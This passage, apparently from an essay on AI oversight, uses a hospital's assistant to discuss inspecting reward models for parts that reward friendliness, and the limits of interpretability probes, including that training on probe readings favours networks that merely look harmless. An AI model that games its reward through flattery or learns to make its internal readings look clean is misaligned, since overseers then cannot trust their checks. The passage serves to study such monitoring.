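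The reward model may be easier to inspect than the policy. Duan and colleagues can see which parts of their score favoured the better answer and which the worse, and they had GPT-5 describe the most important parts. The hospital could use this to spot a part that rewards friendliness. But the descriptions are another model's guesses, and they cover what earns a high score, not what the assistant has learned from it.

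Methods that read a policy's internal activity can also miss faults unlike the ones researchers used to develop them, as happened with the bad-code detector that Wen and colleagues tried. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The hospital should keep these readings out of the reward, because training on them would favour networks whose readings look harmless, whatever the networks had learned.
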